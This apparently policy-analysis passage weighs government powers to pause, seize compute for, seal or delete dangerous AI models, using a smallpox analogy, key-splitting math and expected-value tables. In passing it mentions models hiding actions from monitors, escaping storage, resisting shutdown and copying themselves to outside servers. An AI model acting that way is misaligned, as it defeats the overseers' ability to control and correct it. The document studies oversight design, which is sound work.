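The countries that hold the virus have the most control over research on it, but an escape could harm people anywhere. WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) describes a January 2024 meeting at which Thailand repeated its call to destroy the stocks. Thailand added that as long as the stocks existed, the countries that wanted to keep the virus should pay to make new vaccines cheap for developing countries. A government could similarly require a developer that keeps a dangerous model to pay for defenses against it.

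The dispute changed when scientists built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from scratch. WHO's advisory committee heard about the work in 2016, and the scientists published it in January 2018. An independent group had already warned WHO in 2015 that such technology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. Destroying the two stocks would still prevent theft or an accident at the laboratories that hold them, but it could no longer ensure that nobody would ever have the virus. Destruction also became less clearly irreversible, since scientists might be able to recreate the virus if they needed it, although WHO forbids attempts to do so.

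Even before then, nobody could be sure that the two laboratories held every sample. WHO reports that in June 2014 workers at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, some with smallpox labels. Six contained live virus, including one previously unknown strain. These vials would have survived even if the Assembly had destroyed the official stocks on schedule in 1993.

Model weights are easier to copy than a virus, and the copies are harder to count, so a government would have even less reason to trust a claim that none remain. But training a frontier model from scratch still takes a huge data center and months of work, which few organizations can do, especially in secret. For now, deleting every copy of a dangerous model might therefore protect people more than destroying the smallpox stocks would. This advantage will shrink as training becomes cheaper and more widely understood.

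### Sealed storage

A government that fears theft but doesn't want to lose a model can have the developer encrypt the weights, delete all unencrypted copies, and divide the key among several people. For example, the developer can divide the key among five people so that any three can decrypt the weights together, but any two learn nothing about the key.

The number of keyholders required involves a trade-off. Suppose that over a year a thief has a 5 percent chance of obtaining each keyholder's share, and that each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of losing the share or refusing to use it. If these events are independent, the probabilities are:

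| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that nobody can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five shares makes both theft and accidental loss unlikely. Requiring all five almost rules out theft, but losing any one share would then make the model unrecoverable. The risks would be higher if one event could affect several keyholders, for instance if they all used the same flawed software or answered to the same minister. The developer, a regulator, a court and an independent research body would therefore make a better group than five officials from one ministry. Adding a keyholder from another country would make it even harder for one government to open the file for its own purposes.

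Sealed storage protects only the sealed copy. It doesn't help if a thief already has the weights, and somebody has to verify that the developer has deleted the other copies. The smallpox stocks offer a partial model for this verification. International inspectors visit both laboratories every two years, research on live virus needs WHO's permission, and WHO staff and other witnesses watched the destruction of the forgotten vials. But either laboratory could physically use its virus without WHO's permission.

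Nobody can study a model while it is sealed, so sealing reduces its research value as well as its risk. Keyholders could occasionally open the file for approved tests on computers with no outside connection, and release the results but not the weights. Each opening would briefly bring back the risk of theft, so keyholders should approve only tests that could change a decision.

Sealed storage also makes later deletion simple. If any three of five shares can open the file, destroying three makes it permanently unreadable, because only two remain. The keyholders could agree in advance to destroy three shares on a fixed date unless a majority voted to keep the model. Like a sunset clause, this would make deletion the default, whereas under the smallpox arrangement the virus survived whenever countries failed to agree on a date for destroying it.

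## Ranking the three measures in a worked example

A government suspects that an AI model already in use is dangerous. It can let the model keep running or halt it by ordering a pause, taking control of the compute, or having the weights deleted. In this example, a pause means that the company stops both using and training the model.

The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured the real risks, so the ranking matters less than the reasons for it and the changes that would overturn it.

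### Four choices and their values

The model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it is worth 100. A catastrophe would do harm of 1,000, and a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of causing one if it runs for another month. At the end of the month, evaluators learn whether the model is dangerous, whatever the government chose. The government then lets a safe model run and shuts down a dangerous one for good. Any halt during the month causes a loss of 10.

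If the government lets the model run, the expected value is:

Continuing: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 70 − 60 = 10

During a pause the company keeps the weights under guard, but someone may steal them or the model may escape. If the model is dangerous, there is still a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe:

Pausing: 70 − 10 − 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 70 − 10 − 6 = 54

If officials take control of the compute, they guard the model perfectly. The transition costs 5, and there is a 10 percent chance that they never give the compute back, which would do harm of 200:

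Taking control: 70 − 10 − 5 − 0.1 × 200 = 35

Deletion removes the danger, but if the model proves safe, the company has to spend 60 to retrain it:

Deleting: 0.7 × (100 − 60) − 10 = 28 − 10 = 18

Pausing is therefore best, followed by taking control, then deleting, then continuing. Deleting ranks above continuing only because the evaluators can learn the truth from the company's records. If they need the model itself, the company has to spend the 60 on retraining before anyone can test it, and deleting is worth 70 − 60 − 10 = 0. If retraining is not worthwhile, deleting is worth −10. In both cases, deleting ranks below continuing.

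The pause has a quasi-option value, or value of learning, of 60. If evaluators learned nothing during the pause, the government would face the same odds a month later. It would let the model run, for an expected 10, after losing 10 from the halt and 6 from the storage risk. The pause would then be worth −6, and 54 − (−6) = 60. This is also the expected harm from running a dangerous model, which the government avoids by finding out first. (The sum ignores the small chance that a stored model has already caused the catastrophe. Allowing for that gives 58.8.)

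### Turning points

If s is the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe while in storage, pausing is worth 60 − 300s. Similar calculations give the other turning points.

| Quantity | In the example | Turning point | Result above the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage risk (s) | 2% | 8.3% | Taking control beats pausing |
| Storage risk (s) | 2% | 14% | Deleting beats pausing |
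| Expected loss from non-return of compute | 20 | 37 | Deleting beats taking control |
| Loss from the halt | 10 | 54 | Continuing beats pausing |

Even if the storage risk is above 14 percent, taking control is still worth 35, so deletion comes first only if taking control is also unattractive or impossible. The expected loss from non-return reaches 37 if the chance that officials keep the compute rises to 18.5 percent, or if the harm from their keeping it rises to 370.

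The 8.3 percent figure assumes that storage by officials carries no risk. If their security is no better than the company's, they face the same storage risk, and pausing remains better by 25 however large that risk is. A government that wants to take over a company's compute because the company's security is poor therefore has to show that its own security would be better.

The ranking also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

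| Chance that the model is dangerous | Continuing | Pausing | Taking control | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 84 | 60 | 28 |
| 30% | 10 | 54 | 35 | 18 |
| 60% | −80 | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | −140 | −6 | −15 | −2 |

Pausing is the best choice when the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 6 and 75 percent. Below that range, the danger is too unlikely to justify the halt. Above it, the model is so unlikely to be safe that the government gains little by keeping it.

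The ranking is most fragile when the catastrophe is large. The example assumes the catastrophe is only ten times as bad as a safe model is good. Pausing loses first place once the harm exceeds about 4,200. At 10,000, pausing is worth 0, while taking control is still worth 35 and deleting 18. For a catastrophe that could kill most people, the choice would depend almost entirely on which measure leaves the least danger, and a small error in estimating that danger could reverse the order.

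### The order in which to use the measures

A government that has paused a model can still take control of the compute or delete the weights. If it starts by taking control, it can still delete the weights, but it has already paid for the transition and created the risk that officials won't give the compute back. After deleting the weights, it can only allow the company to retrain.

The value of 54 leaves out part of this advantage, because it assumes that the government keeps to the pause for the whole month. Suppose the 2 percent storage risk is an average. In nine cases out of ten the company's security is sound and there is no risk, but in one case out of ten the risk is 20 percent. Inspectors can tell which soon after the pause begins. If security is sound, the pause is worth 60. If it is poor, continuing the pause would be worth 0, so officials take control instead and get 35. The expected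 value is:

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 35 = 57.5

If officials cannot take control, they can delete the weights when security is poor, and the expected value is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 18 = 55.8. Both figures are higher than 54, although the average storage risk is the same.

Starting with a pause is right only when the government can expect to have time for the next step, so the inspectors have to be quick. If they need three days, the government bears a tenth of the month's storage risk before it can respond, and 57.5 falls to 56.9. The loss would be much larger if thieves were already copying the weights when the pause began.

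### When the assumptions fail

The table shows what happens when one assumption fails and the others hold. The best choice in each row is in bold.

| Change to the example | Continuing | Pausing | Taking control | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | **54** | 35 | 18 |
| Nobody learns anything during the halt | **10** | −6 | −25 | −10 |
| A halt lets a rival gain, for a further loss of 50 | **10** | 4 | −15 | −32 |
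| The company defies half of all orders | 10 | 32 | **35** | 14 |
| Someone else is already running a copy | −38 | **0** | −25 | −42 |

If nobody learns anything, the government does best to let the model run, because the gamble is worth taking and a halt only postpones it. If the chance of danger were above 37 percent, however, deletion would be best, because running the model would bring a large expected loss and waiting would not help anyone decide.

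Pausing can be better than continuing even if the evaluators are imperfect. If their tests never flag a safe model as dangerous and catch a dangerous one with probability q, pausing is worth 60q − 6, which exceeds the 10 from continuing once q is above about 27 percent. False alarms lower the value of pausing. If the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models but also flag one safe model in ten, pausing is worth 48 − 6 − 7 = 35.

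Any halt causes a loss by letting a rival gain, but this loss does not change the order of the three measures if they delay the company equally. Continuing becomes the best choice once the loss exceeds 44. A month's pause is unlikely to cause a loss that large if the rival needs about a year to catch up. Deletion is likely to cause a larger loss than a pause because retraining takes months.

The rival's model may also be dangerous. If a halt would prompt the rival to run an equally risky model, the danger would only shift to that model. If the probability of this is ρ, pausing is worth 54 − 60ρ, which is still better than continuing unless ρ is above 73 percent. If the rival would run its model whatever the government does, the danger from that model gives the government little reason to prefer one choice over another.

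The case for taking control is stronger if the company might defy an order to pause. A company that defies the order keeps running the model, so the government gets 10 instead of 54. If officials must choose one measure at the start, taking control is better than ordering a pause once the chance of defiance exceeds 43 percent. Ordering deletion doesn't solve the problem, because a company willing to ignore an order to pause may also ignore an order to delete, or keep a secret copy.

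Officials can also start with an order and take control only if it is defied. If they notice defiance within three days, the model has run for a tenth of the month, which adds an expected loss of 6, so taking control then is worth 35 − 6 = 29. With an even chance of defiance, starting with an order is worth the average of 54 and 29, or 41.5. This is more than the 35 from taking control at once, and starting with an order remains better as long as the chance of defiance is below 76 percent.

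This makes checking compliance at least as important as punishing defiance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an emergency order, and would require officials to verify this through audits, inspections or data from the system. The bill would not give officials direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so they would still depend on the company to shut the model down.

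If someone else is already running a copy, none of the three measures can stop it, and deletion becomes the worst choice because it adds the loss from retraining without ending the danger. If the chance that a copy exists is only even, deletion beats pausing when the storage risk exceeds 28 percent, rather than 14 percent.

The California government's November 2026 report on AI safety acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report recommends that companies plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and that independent experts regularly check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere.

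### A rule for emergencies

The example supports letting officials take reversible steps quickly while requiring more process before irreversible ones, partly because officials do harm when they act against a safe model.

| Measure | Gain over continuing in the emergency | Loss if used on a model known to be safe | Misuses that cancel one proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 44 | 10 | 4.4 |
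| Taking control | 25 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Deleting | 8 | 70 | 0.1 |

A power to pause is worth having even if officials misuse it four times for every real emergency. A power to delete immediately does more harm than good if they misuse it more than about once in nine emergencies. If officials can already order a pause, a power to delete immediately adds nothing in this example, because they would do better to pause.

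A hearing is also worth more if it comes after the order to pause the model. Suppose a hearing settles within ten days whether the model is dangerous. If the model runs during the hearing, the expected harm is a third of 60, and the outcome is worth 70 − 20 = 50. If officials pause the model first, they lose a third of the 10 from the halt and a third of the 6 from storage risk, so the outcome is worth about 65, almost 15 more.

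Deletion is different because the model can stay switched off while a court considers the evidence. Keeping the model halted and stored for ten more days, to allow an extra hearing, causes a loss of about 5. A wrongful deletion forces the company to spend 60 on retraining, so the hearing is worthwhile if it has at least a 9 percent chance of preventing one.

Pausing and deletion also need different standards of evidence. Pausing is better than continuing once the chance of danger is about 6 percent, but deletion is better than pausing only above 75 percent. If a law set the same standard for every measure, requiring strong proof would prevent many useful pauses, and requiring only reasonable suspicion would allow too many deletions.

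One recent proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, follows part of this pattern. Officials could order a company to take steps proportionate to the incident. The listed steps start with slowing the model or limiting its compute, and include disabling one of its abilities and switching users to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the same order could not require deleting them. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If officials did not reply within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

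California's proposal is similar. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The recommendations have no legal force unless state legislators adopt them.

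Both proposals set a high bar for the first step. The federal bill requires officials to find that an incident has already occurred, though it need not have caused harm. A model that hid its actions from monitors would qualify, unless it did so during a test. California would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. These conditions suit a long shutdown or a takeover better than a month's pause, which is worthwhile on much weaker evidence in the worked example.

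Critics doubt that officials should have even the faster power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says such a law is very unlikely to let the government stop an intrusion immediately. He thinks the law is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", and that companies might meet the official standard and stop competing to be safer.

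If Thierer is right about speed, the pause loses much of its value. An order that takes effect only after 20 days lets the model do two-thirds of the month's expected harm, or 40. His point about misuse is an argument for limiting the power, since in the example the power is still worth having with about four needless pauses for each justified one, but not with ten. The example also sets the loss from a needless pause at only 10. If officials could use the threat of a pause to make a company change its political content, the harm would be much greater, and the public might never see it because the company could give in before officials issued an order.

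A pause also becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. If each month brings a loss of 10 from the halt and 6 from storage risk, a pause that takes more than about 3.75 months to reveal the truth is worse than letting the model run. This limit may be too strict, because researchers can also learn how to store the model more safely. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause brings as much danger as 7.5 months at the initial rate. But customers and staff may leave faster as the pause goes on, which would shorten the limit.

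The time limit also prevents officials from avoiding the stricter process. If they needed a judge's permission to delete a model but could renew a pause indefinitely, they could make the model worthless without asking a judge. The ratchet thesis, that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis, is another reason not to leave renewal to the officials who ordered the pause. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders. A better rule would end each order after perhaps 30 days unless someone outside the agency approved an extension, and would require stronger evidence for each extension.

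How the rule applies to control of compute depends on the form of control. An order that limits how a company uses its chips is close to a pause, so officials could issue it just as quickly. If officials run the data centers themselves, they might not give back control, and that risk accounts for more than half of the 35 lost when they take over the compute of a company whose model is safe. A court should therefore approve such a takeover beforehand if it can do so within a day or two, and otherwise review it within days. A transfer of ownership should require a new law, because a government that can already operate the data centers could not act any faster by owning them.

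The rule needs an exception for cases where delay could cause irreversible harm. If the storage risk is 20 percent a month instead of 2, waiting ten more days to delete the weights brings an expected loss of about 23, and the hearing is worthwhile only if it has at least a 39 percent chance of preventing a wrongful deletion. If thieves are already copying the weights, even a day may be too long. Officials could then have the company disconnect the storage or seal the weights, and ask an on-call judge to approve deletion if neither would work in time.
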